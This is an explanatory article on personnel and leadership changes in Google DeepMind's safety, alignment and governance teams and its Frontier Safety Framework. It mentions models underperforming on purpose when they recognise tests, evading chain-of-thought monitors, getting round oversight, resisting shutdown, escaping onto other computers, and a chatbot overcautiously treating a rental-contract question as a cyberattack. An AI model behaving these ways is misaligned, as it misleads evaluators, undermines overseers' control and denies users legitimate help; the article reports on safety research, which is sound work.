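# Staff moves and leadership changes in Google DeepMind's safety and governance teams

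## The teams and what each one does

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. The combined laboratory, "DeepMind" for short, builds the Gemini models behind Google's chatbot and its search engine's AI features. Hassabis ran it until August 2026, when he became its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, now leads it and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis told employees about these changes in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026).

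Some of DeepMind's staff work on keeping its models from doing harm, or on how companies and governments should handle AI. Many of them came from, or left for, a few other employers. OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research institute that began at Oxford and is now an independent nonprofit. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the UK government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

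News reports tend to call all of this work "safety". A typical headline is DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team that moved was the AI responsibility team, about 90 people who test models and study their social effects. Google did not move its alignment researchers in with its lobbyists, though a reader who saw only the headline could easily think it had. Most of the moves in DeepMind's history make sense only when it is clear which kind of work the person did.

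### Alignment, governance and responsibility

Anca Dragan directs DeepMind's work on alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Within that work, Rohin Shah leads the AGI safety and alignment team, which studies severe risks from advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system able to match people across most intellectual tasks.) The Shallow Review, an online survey of technical safety research, lists the subteams in its entry *Google Deepmind*. One works on "amplified oversight", more often called scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Another works on interpretability, or working out what goes on inside a model. Others assess risks, build safeguards, automate parts of alignment research, or study how people might lose control of a model and how to prevent it.

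Alignment researchers usually produce a method or an experimental result, and a paper about it. In 2025, for example, Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They found that models struggle to evade such a monitor when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning. Other researchers read papers like this, and so do the people who train and run Gemini, and the findings can change how they work. DeepMind has said that it will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if it judges that its internal use of a model poses an unacceptable risk.

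Sometimes the team's research affects only its own decisions. In 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into readable pieces, had done badly on practical tasks. The interpretability researchers then gave the tool lower priority.

AI governance is research and policy work on the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how AI is built and used. Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, is the best-known person working on it at DeepMind. A governance researcher might write a definition, a risk threshold, or a proposal for how a company or a state should behave. DeepMind's executives, Google's policy staff and outside officials read this work, and it can affect what the company commits to and which regulation it supports.

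One threshold shows how this works and how blurred the line with alignment can be. The February 2025 version of the company's rulebook for severe risks used stealth and situational awareness to define exploratory thresholds. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use details of the setting in which a model runs. Later that year, Mary Phuong and colleagues from both fields, including Dafoe and Shah, published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, on how to test models for these abilities. The April 2026 version of the rulebook, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has a threshold in nearly the same words as the 2025 version. Once a model reaches it, DeepMind has to assess periodically whether the model could undermine human control.

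Governance research is also easy to confuse with lobbying. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body for the most advanced AI, staffed by technical experts and answerable to the US government, as Axios reported in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Governance researchers can help assess whether such a body would do any good, while policy staff such as Owen Larter, whose title was senior director of frontier AI policy and global affairs, speak for the company on the subject.

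Responsibility work is closer to the product. Helen King has been DeepMind's vice president for responsibility. According to an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report, summarised by Blueprint for Free Speech in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, the AI responsibility team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. The team's test results and risk reviews go to the people who build the model and those who approve its release, and can affect whether it is released and with what restrictions.

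In September 2026 this team moved from DeepMind to global affairs, Google's central division for lobbying and public policy. Google also has a separate Trust & Safety organisation under Laurie Richardson, who wrote the introduction to the company's yearly report on this work, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, with King (Richardson and King, 2026). According to the report (Google, 2026), one team of specialists ran more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which they tried to misuse the company's own systems.

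### A biological-weapons test, from evaluation to launch

The *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out how DeepMind determines whether a newly trained Gemini model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The procedure starts well before testing.

Staff first identify the foreseeable routes to severe harm and define the smallest set of abilities a model would need to make one of them possible. Google DeepMind calls this threshold a critical capability level. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help to raise the expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The April 2026 version added a lower, "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe.

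Two groups appear to be involved. The Shallow Review assigns the threat models, the evaluations and the framework itself to a subteam on the technical side. The Journal assigned the weapons tests to the responsibility team. Neither description makes clear how the two groups divide the work.

Next come what DeepMind calls early warning evaluations. Testers give the model extra tools and computing time, since a determined attacker would do the same. They also set an alert threshold, meant to be crossed if the model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. A model that recognises a test could underperform on purpose, and a low score would then mean very little. Whether a model would do this is an alignment question, so the weapons test depends on the answer to it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the problem in its weapons chapter,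 under the heading of evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

An alert of this kind has probably gone off at least once. In 2025 Google released Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems. Google's own review found that the model might have reached the alert threshold for weapons, The Decoder reported in *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. The alert threshold is set below the critical level. After an alert, DeepMind must look more closely, with internal and outside experts, and draw up a response plan. The plan will usually consist of safeguards, but staff may instead raise the alert threshold if they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. In July 2026 King told Axios that the critical level had not yet been reached.

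When a model does reach the level, staff build safeguards such as extra safety training, monitoring, identity checks for users and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. They then estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough to release. They may take rival products into account, because releasing the model adds less danger if another company already offers an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. That reasoning is reasonable for a single launch but less comforting across the industry, since every company can point to the most careless competitor.

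The last step is the launch review. DeepMind releases the model to outsiders only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk. The framework doesn't name that function, but Google says in its *Progress Report* that a DeepMind forum called Launch Review "approves model releases", so this is presumably the body that receives the test results and the safety case. King said of this rule that if a model reached a critical level without appropriate safeguards, "we would not be launching".

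For weapons risks, though, Google DeepMind requires safeguards on use only when outsiders get the model. It can keep developing the model and using it internally if it judges that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are secure enough. It can also skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the same unnamed function agrees. Google counts access for trusted biosecurity researchers as low-risk. A bad result on a biology test can therefore hold back a public launch without necessarily slowing work on the next model.

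### The councils

DeepMind has also had two internal safety councils. *Responsibility & Safety*, an undated Google DeepMind web page that was online in March 2026, briefly describes both. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and King co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council. It evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's published rules for its AI work, and advises the teams concerned. Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which works with the other council on extreme risks from powerful future systems.

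Legg's AGI Safety Council appears to be separate from the "AGI Futures Council" that Google described in February 2026. The Futures Council consists of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and it makes recommendations to the board and management on the long-term benefits and risks of AGI. DeepMind's page still listed the Safety Council a month after Google described the Futures Council. This is decent evidence that the two are different bodies, but not proof, because the page may have been out of date. It cannot be confirmed whether either of the older councils survived the changes of August and September 2026, or whether they kept the same chairs.

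According to the published descriptions, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Futures Council advise, while Launch Review approves. Yet Google describes the councils' leaders or members but gives no chair or membership for Launch Review.

### Who holds the posts

The most recent confirmation is for Dragan, who published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* with Raluca Ada Popa on 13 October 2026. The post, Google's public explanation of its precautions for that model, shows that she was still speaking for the company on safety after the September reorganization. Her title comes from an older page, *Anca Dragan*, on the site of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, which lists her as DeepMind's director of AI safety and alignment and as an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley. FAR.AI's page *Rohin Shah* gives his title as AGI safety and alignment team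 lead. Both pages are undated and were online in July 2026, so Shah's role is confirmed only up to that summer.

King was vice president of responsibility when Axios quoted her on 16 July 2026, before the responsibility team left DeepMind. It cannot be confirmed whether she moved with the team, stayed at DeepMind or took a new title. The best evidence for Legg's role is the March 2026 copy of DeepMind's page, which lists him as co-founder and chief AGI scientist.

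Dafoe's position in late 2026 is the hardest to establish and cannot be confirmed. He co-authored DeepMind papers in 2025, including *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the laboratory's main statement of its alignment plans. But authorship is weak evidence of his role, since papers can appear long after the work is done and co-authors need not belong to the same team.

A confirmed change of job title can show who a person works for, what subject they are responsible for and sometimes whom they report to. It can also show why they moved, if they explain this publicly. It doesn't show how much money or computing power came with the post, which matters a great deal in alignment research because experiments on the largest models are expensive. For example, we can't tell from Dragan's title, "director of AI safety and alignment", whether her researchers get the computing time they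 ask for.

It is just as hard to tell from a title who has authority over launches. King told a reporter that "we" would not launch a dangerous model, but DeepMind has not said who "we" are. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 rules by a member of GovAI's staff, criticises the rules for the same omission. They do not establish who can block a deployment, it says, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The responsibility team's move to global affairs changed which division its 90 people work for, but an organisation chart cannot show whether a worrying result from one of their biology tests now counts for less at Launch Review.

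## Alignment researchers who left: Jan Leike, Geoffrey Irving and Alex Turner

Jan Leike, Geoffrey Irving and Alex Turner worked on alignment at DeepMind. Leike left for OpenAI and later joined Anthropic. Irving left for the UK government and then co-founded a nonprofit. Turner resigned in June 2026 over a military contract, with no job to go to. Irving and Turner have explained at length why they left DeepMind, but Leike gives no reason in his own account of his career.

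### Jan Leike

Leike completed a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory in 2016. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high reward, a score for how well it did. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Jan Leike* on MDWiki, he spent six months at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and then joined DeepMind, where he worked with Shane Legg. On his personal page, Leike describes his work at DeepMind as prototyping reinforcement learning from human feedback.

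For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward. In 2017 Leike, Legg and several co-authors, among them Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, described a way to train systems on such tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward, so people had to judge only a small part of what the system did.

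The method fails when people can't tell which of two results is better. Leike, Legg and four others proposed a solution in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Researchers would first train AI helpers on easier tasks, then use them to help people judge harder ones. Someone assessing a thousand-page report, for example, might have one helper check the sums and another look up the references. Repeating this step should let people supervise work well beyond what they could judge alone, as long as errors don't build up from one round to the next.

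According to MDWiki, Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021. There he helped develop InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions, and later ChatGPT. The 2022 InstructGPT paper used the same basic procedure as the 2017 paper, but with text instead of clips. People ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained the language model to score well on the predictions.

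OpenAI already had the method when Leike moved there from DeepMind, as its staff had co-written the 2017 paper. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Irving recalled that Christiano and Alec Radford had tried human feedback on language at OpenAI around the summer of 2017, without success. Leike brought several years' experience with the method and the 2018 plan for extending it.

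In mid-2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to solve alignment for AI systems much more capable than people. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains that the team planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and have it do the rest of the work. This plan applied the 2018 idea of AI helpers to alignment research itself.

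Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that he had disagreed with its leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said that safety culture and processes had come second to products.

Leike joined Anthropic the same month to work on scalable oversight and on automating alignment research, as The Verge reported in *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was his co-author from 2017. Leike also planned to study weak-to-strong generalization, or whether a strong model can learn good behaviour from a weaker, error-prone supervisor. He had published on it with Sutskever and others at OpenAI, so he was largely continuing the Superalignment agenda.

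Leike reported mixed results in *Alignment is not solved*, a post from January 2026. Anthropic's newer models had done much better in automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the outcome. But his team had spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for "hard fuzzy tasks", difficult work with no clear way to check the answer, and had made little progress. This is roughly the problem he described in 2018. He still expects the solution to come from an automated researcher, because people will be able to read and understand the work of a system no more capable than they are.

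Leike's current title is uncertain. His own page and *Jan Leike*, a profile on the site of the research mentoring programme MATS, both describe him as co-leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team, but neither is dated. In September 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) called Evan Hubinger the company's alignment science lead. The two men may share the job, or Hubinger may have taken it over.

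### Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI and DeepMind

Irving, who had worked at Google Brain, joined OpenAI in 2017 and led its Reflection Team. In 2018 he, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, a method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person who could not answer it unaided judges which argued better. Training rewards each system for winning, which should push it to expose the other's mistakes. The person has to settle only the point on which the two sides end up disagreeing, which should be much easier than checking a whole answer. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

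Irving hired Beth Barnes to test that assumption with people in place of AI systems. Her debaters argued over the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the background material. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and was able to block all but one by changing the rules. In the remaining one, the dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong, and the dishonest one could answer that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving told 80,000 Hours that researchers still have no good solution, and that other methods of scalable oversight will probably have the same problem.

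The exact date of Geoffrey Irving's move to DeepMind is unclear. He was still at OpenAI in early 2019, when he wrote a document arguing that language was enough to reach AGI. By about 2022 he was working on DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot that he and his colleagues trained, partly on human feedback, to answer factual questions without saying anything harmful. He led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team.

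Irving still remembers what happened when the team added some poetry to Sparrow's training so that it could write poems too. The model kept avoiding racist answers to factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. Its good behaviour had not carried over from one kind of task to another. Irving had been arguing about this problem since his time at OpenAI, where he and Amodei sketched their positions on a blackboard in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew more capable. Irving thought too much might change once models surpassed human ability for that to hold.

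His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that a much more capable one would surely generalise better. Irving accepted that generalisation may improve with capability, but replied that current models still make odd mistakes. He said Claude Fable had recently treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. This is weak evidence, since an overcautious filter is a different fault from a model with bad aims, and the Sparrow episode is better evidence, though old.

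### From DeepMind to AISI

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023. AISI announced his appointment in February 2024. He started in April as a research director and later became chief scientist.

Irving gave two main reasons that year in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices when the market rewarded speed. He also thought he would have more effect at AISI because few senior technical people worked close to policy. All but one of the people he consulted thought AISI was the better choice.

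Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety work inside a company can speed up AI progress in general. He thought the benefits outweighed this risk in many cases, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

At AISI, Irving first worked on safety cases for loss of control. Soon after arriving, he also checked the technical wording of the commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. He initially spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases. By the end, he divided about 80% of it among most of AISI's research teams and spent the rest on alignment.

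In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving stood by his reasons for joining the institute but took back an assumption behind them. When he left DeepMind, he believed he was setting technical safety research aside, because he thought most of the research he would want to do belonged inside a company with the newest models and the computing power to train them. He now calls this "a bad take" and attributes it partly to his "AI lab blinders". Some research does need a company's resources, such as full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the inside of the most capable models. But he argues that people who do that research can easily come to see it as the only kind that matters. In his view, this combines with shared tastes and "a dose of groupthink" to limit the range of strategies the companies' safety teams try.

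Irving doesn't regret leaving DeepMind, only having thought that it meant giving up research. His time at AISI offers some support for his later view that it didn't. When AISI began studying AI control (ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned), no developer had such defences in place, so AISI's researchers had to simulate them and then attack the simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind. Irving doesn't claim that AISI caused this, but the work shows that outsiders can start on a problem before the companies have anything to test. When he made this argument, he was about to start an independent research organisation, so he had an interest in it.

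He left AISI in 2026, for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Resolution

The new organisation is Resolution, a nonprofit that launched under the name Sequent. Irving is its co-founder and chief scientist. It brings together members of AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Another founder is Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. The founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and $100 million to $150 million in initial funding.

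Irving's complaint about narrow strategies shaped the plan. The founders expect companies to keep doing experiments on current models, so they will put much more into theory. They hope to prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a training method such as debate would make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare given enough time and data. They will also use AI heavily to do the research, because they think it can make faster progress where a proof can show whether it is right. They admit that each of their approaches could fail, so they are funding several at once. Irving is therefore again researching debate, which he helped propose at OpenAI, including the flaw that Barnes found.

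The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them better access to models and spared them much of the cost of security. They stayed outside partly because they "might need to yell" if they find only reasons to think alignment is hard, and they want to be free to do so. They also worried that a company would draw them into its more urgent work. They acknowledge that their choice has a downside for others, because experienced alignment researchers are scarce and Resolution will compete with other nonprofits for them.

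Irving told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave, as he did, and join governments, because the companies already have so many of them that one more adds little. He said it would probably be bad if they all left at once. Rohin Shah, who stayed at DeepMind, has argued for working inside a company. Irving's argument is reasonable for the next person to leave, but it depends on the remaining researchers picking up that person's work, and he offers little evidence that they do.

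### Alex Turner and the Pentagon contract

Turner, a research scientist who worked on alignment, left DeepMind on 9 June 2026, about six weeks after Google agreed to let the US military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Most public information about his campaign against the contract comes from his own account, mainly his article *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

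Turner saw the contract as the end of a series of broken promises. According to Hassabis, the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 DeepMind pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's AI Principles excluded weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Google dropped those exclusions in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Hassabis later said that the principles had not changed, a claim Turner considers plainly untrue.

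In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept all lawful uses of their models. Turner responded with a 25-page proposal for a contract that Google could offer instead. The contract would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. Google's chief scientist would have appointed a body to review contracts, and a yearly report to the company's AI staff would have disclosed any time executives overrode it.

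Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it first, but the senior staff never answered Turner. Google signed the Pentagon contract a few weeks later. Turner learned of it from a group chat and says that Google never announced it internally. He has conceded that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, but argued that Google could then have declined to sign.

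Turner had also tried to persuade Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge, and in March 2026 he publicly backed Anthropic in its legal fight with the Pentagon. Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat, reasoning that the contract would otherwise have contained something binding. Dean left Google in August to start a company, and nothing public connects his departure with the contract.

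Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that Google's agreement with the Pentagon says the company's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts said this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to comply. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, read the contract as also requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that prevents a lawful use the government wants.

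Turner also objects on alignment grounds. DeepMind plans to catch deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought. Google's staff could not do this on a classified network, which is cut off from Google's own systems, and Turner doubts that the military would have trained people to do it instead. He is guessing about how the military will run the model, but if he is right, one of DeepMind's main safeguards would be missing where a failure could be especially serious.

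Google defended itself in a memo to staff, saying that it "proudly" works with the US military and intends to continue. It did not respond to Nolan, who said the company could argue that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, and that refusing could bring serious legal and business risks. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months.

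Hassabis made his case for influence from within before the contract, and Turner quotes it to attack it. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safety arrangements that would not depend on trusting anyone. He later worked to build "real trust" with Google so that he would be included when safety questions came up and could help decide them. Turner also reports Hassabis's view that AI companies need to work with democratic governments.

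Turner answers that Hassabis had his "seat at the table" throughout, and the contract still gave nothing binding to the employees who had objected. Close to 600 of them had signed an open letter after news of the likely deal got out. Turner asks when influence from within would ever win an enforceable term if it could not win one here. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

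The contract counts against Hassabis's approach, but it is only one case. Turner allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, though nobody outside the negotiations can check. Turner has also acknowledged that Google apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which suggests that internal objections sometimes work. On the other hand, pressure from the Pentagon can't fully explain the terms, because Google seems to have settled for less than OpenAI did under similar pressure. Bullock thought OpenAI had obtained what looked like a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, although OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

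### How many researchers leave

Irving and Turner left over how to make AI safe and what it should be used for, but other DeepMind staff have had more ordinary reasons. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that current and former employees described large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science towards improving Gemini.

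Nolan's report included figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information. DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. The 2023 figure may be unusually high because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain that quarter, and the 2026 figure doesn't cover the full quarter. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta three.

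Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The remaining 40% would include any researcher who left for AISI or a nonprofit. Zeki counts all research and engineering staff except managers and executives. It does not separate safety researchers from the rest, so the figures can't show whether safety staff are leaving faster than their colleagues.

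## Allan Dafoe and other arrivals from universities and policy institutes

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who began by studying war. According to the Oxford Martin School's profile page, *Allan Dafoe*, he worked at Yale on why great powers stay at peace and how concern for reputation and honour can lead states to fight. The page dates his time as a Yale professor to before 2016, but he probably stayed longer. *Governing the AI Revolution*, CISAC's page for a talk he gave at Stanford, lists him as both an assistant professor at Yale and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale threats to humanity. Dafoe then moved to Oxford, where he founded GovAI within the institute in 2018.

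### The 2018 research agenda

In *AI Governance* (2018), published the year GovAI opened, Dafoe set out what he thought the new field should study. He asked readers to imagine that, a year later, a leading laboratory realizes that 6 to 24 months of intense effort would probably let it build systems with superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or AI research. The question was what the laboratory and governments should do, and Dafoe thought almost nobody was working on the answer.

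Dafoe divided the missing research into three parts. The first, the technical landscape, covers how fast and how broadly AI will advance, how to measure and forecast this, and how hard it will be to make advanced systems safe. The second, politics, covers how AI might change jobs, surveillance and forms of government, whether states will take control of the technology, and how rivals could avoid a race or check that everyone keeps to an agreement. The third, "ideal governance", covers which values and institutions people would choose for managing the change if they could design them in advance.

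Dafoe named four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. It could make dictatorships almost impossible to overthrow, or set off a war between great powers. People could build superhuman systems that are not aligned with human values. Or competition could gradually push everyone to give up what they care about to keep up. He thought misalignment was much more likely if laboratories are racing, since safety work takes time. He concluded that the right institutions would be almost enough to deal with all four risks. That seems too strong for misalignment, because an institution can give researchers more time but can't guarantee that they will find a method that works.

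Dafoe thanked Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving for comments, conversations or related work, so he already knew technical researchers when he wrote the paper.

### The move to DeepMind

DeepMind hired Dafoe for a senior role in 2021. Neither his own biography nor GovAI's biography of him gives the month. Oxford would not let him keep his university post alongside the DeepMind job, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on that post. GovAI therefore left Oxford and became an independent nonprofit.

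Biographies of Dafoe give different titles, mostly because some are out of date. He started as head of Long-term Strategy and Governance, the title given in two undated research institute profiles, *Allan Dafoe* from CSER at Cambridge and *Allan Dafoe* from IGCC at the University of California. By July 2024 he was Director of Frontier Safety and Governance. In a biography from that month in *Select Recorded Talks*, he described the job as overseeing tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment and safeguards, along with strategy, policy and governance. His latest known title, Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance, comes from GovAI's *Team* page. The page has a 2026 copyright date but no month, so it is unclear from this source whether he kept the post after DeepMind changed leaders in August 2026.

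A user called vishal posted the early team's advertisement for research scientists on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on AI risk. The new staff would map the long-term risks and opportunities of AI and recommend "actions, norms, and institutional structures" for handling it, which was close to Dafoe's 2018 agenda. The team wanted historians, economists and philosophers as well as people who knew the technology. A leader of DeepMind's technical safety work replied that the governance and technical safety teams were building close links so that they could design governance and alignment mechanisms together.

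By 2026 the job focused more on advising executives. Google DeepMind advertised, with an April deadline, for a *Researcher, Frontier Strategy & Governance* to brief senior leaders on AGI governance, write memos that the company's decision makers could easily absorb, and look for research likely to affect executives' decisions. The team still did its own research, but a specialist in arms-control treaties, for example, could now expect to spend much of the week explaining to managers what that research meant for DeepMind.

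### From a research paper to a company rule

The team's best-documented influence on company policy began with *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which argued that developers should test models for dangers on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ten of the 21 authors worked at DeepMind, including Dafoe, who was listed last. The others came from GovAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits. Jade Leung, one of the OpenAI authors, had helped found and lead GovAI and is now AISI's chief technology officer.

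Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to ask whether a model is able to cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to. For the first question, they listed nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deceiving people, helping to build weapons, and escaping onto other computers. For the second, testers would look for behaviour such as resisting shutdown or pursuing long-term goals that nobody had given the model. They advised developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm when somebody misused it or when it was misaligned.

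The results were supposed to affect training as well as release. Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller or earlier models for warning signs. Bad enough results would be a reason to delay the run, pause it or train a weaker model instead. Shevlane and colleagues advised companies not to make firm promises to customers or investors about launch dates, because these would make it harder to stop. They also wanted outside researchers and auditors to test models, and thought that a regulator or auditor might eventually have to approve risky training runs.

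In May 2024, DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the rulebook behind the biological-weapons test described earlier. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) applied the same sequence of threshold, early-warning test and response plan to biology, cybersecurity, models that act on their own, and AI research.

Google DeepMind's current rules for models that do AI research differ from its weapons rules because DeepMind is partly measuring itself. It sets one threshold at the point where using a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. A higher threshold applies when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. DeepMind can get early warning from tests or from how much its own research has sped up. It reasons that no outside group is likely to put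 much more effort into this than it does. If a model reaches either threshold, DeepMind recommends tighter security for the weights and requires a safety case before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways.

Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026), which was still the latest in July 2026. The first version dealt mostly with people misusing a model. Version 2.0 added an approach to "deceptive alignment", in which a system deliberately undermines human control, according to Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). DeepMind therefore took nearly two years to bring the paper's second question, what a model is inclined to do, into its rules.

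*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0, which added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended safety cases to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls for stronger security where the danger is misuse, with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

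Version 3.1, the current version, omits some of the paper's more demanding advice. Shevlane and colleagues wanted bad results to be able to halt training, but version 3.1 does not require this if the weights are secure enough. They also wanted independent auditors, whereas DeepMind brings in outside experts "as needed" and makes the decision itself. DeepMind "aims" to tell the authorities if a model at a critical level poses a material risk to the public that the company has not dealt with.

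Dafoe's team deserves a good share of the credit for the paper and the first framework, but many others worked on both. Dragan and colleagues credited a Frontier Safety Team with coordinating the first version across the company. That team probably reported to Dafoe, given how he described his job two months later. Five people developed version 2.0, including Lewis Ho, a co-author of the 2023 paper, and Rohin Shah, from the alignment side. They worked under nine leaders, among them Dafoe, Dragan, King and Hassabis.

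Dafoe did not sign the announcement of version 3.0. At some point after July 2024, "Strategy" also replaced "Safety" in his title. Together, these facts suggest that the testing work and the rulebook passed to other people. But a missing signature is weak evidence, and he was still co-writing papers on dangerous capabilities in 2025.

### Dafoe's outside positions

Dafoe kept a leading role at GovAI after joining DeepMind, for a time as its president. A critic who posts online as Ofer saw this as a serious conflict of interest. GovAI studies how governments should regulate AI companies, and one of its leaders now worked for a company whose share price such regulation could affect. GovAI agreed it had to manage conflicts like this. It said people would step back from decisions in which they had a clear interest, such as a ranking of AI laboratories, and that it wanted a board with no majority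 from industry, policy or academia. It also said it was not taking money from private companies.

Recusal works well enough for a decision such as a ranking, but it does less to address the concern that an institute with a DeepMind employee among its leaders might never choose to study certain questions. The conflict is smaller now. Dafoe still called himself a trustee in July 2024, but GovAI's 2026 page lists him only as an affiliate, and none of its four directors has a listed job at an AI laboratory.

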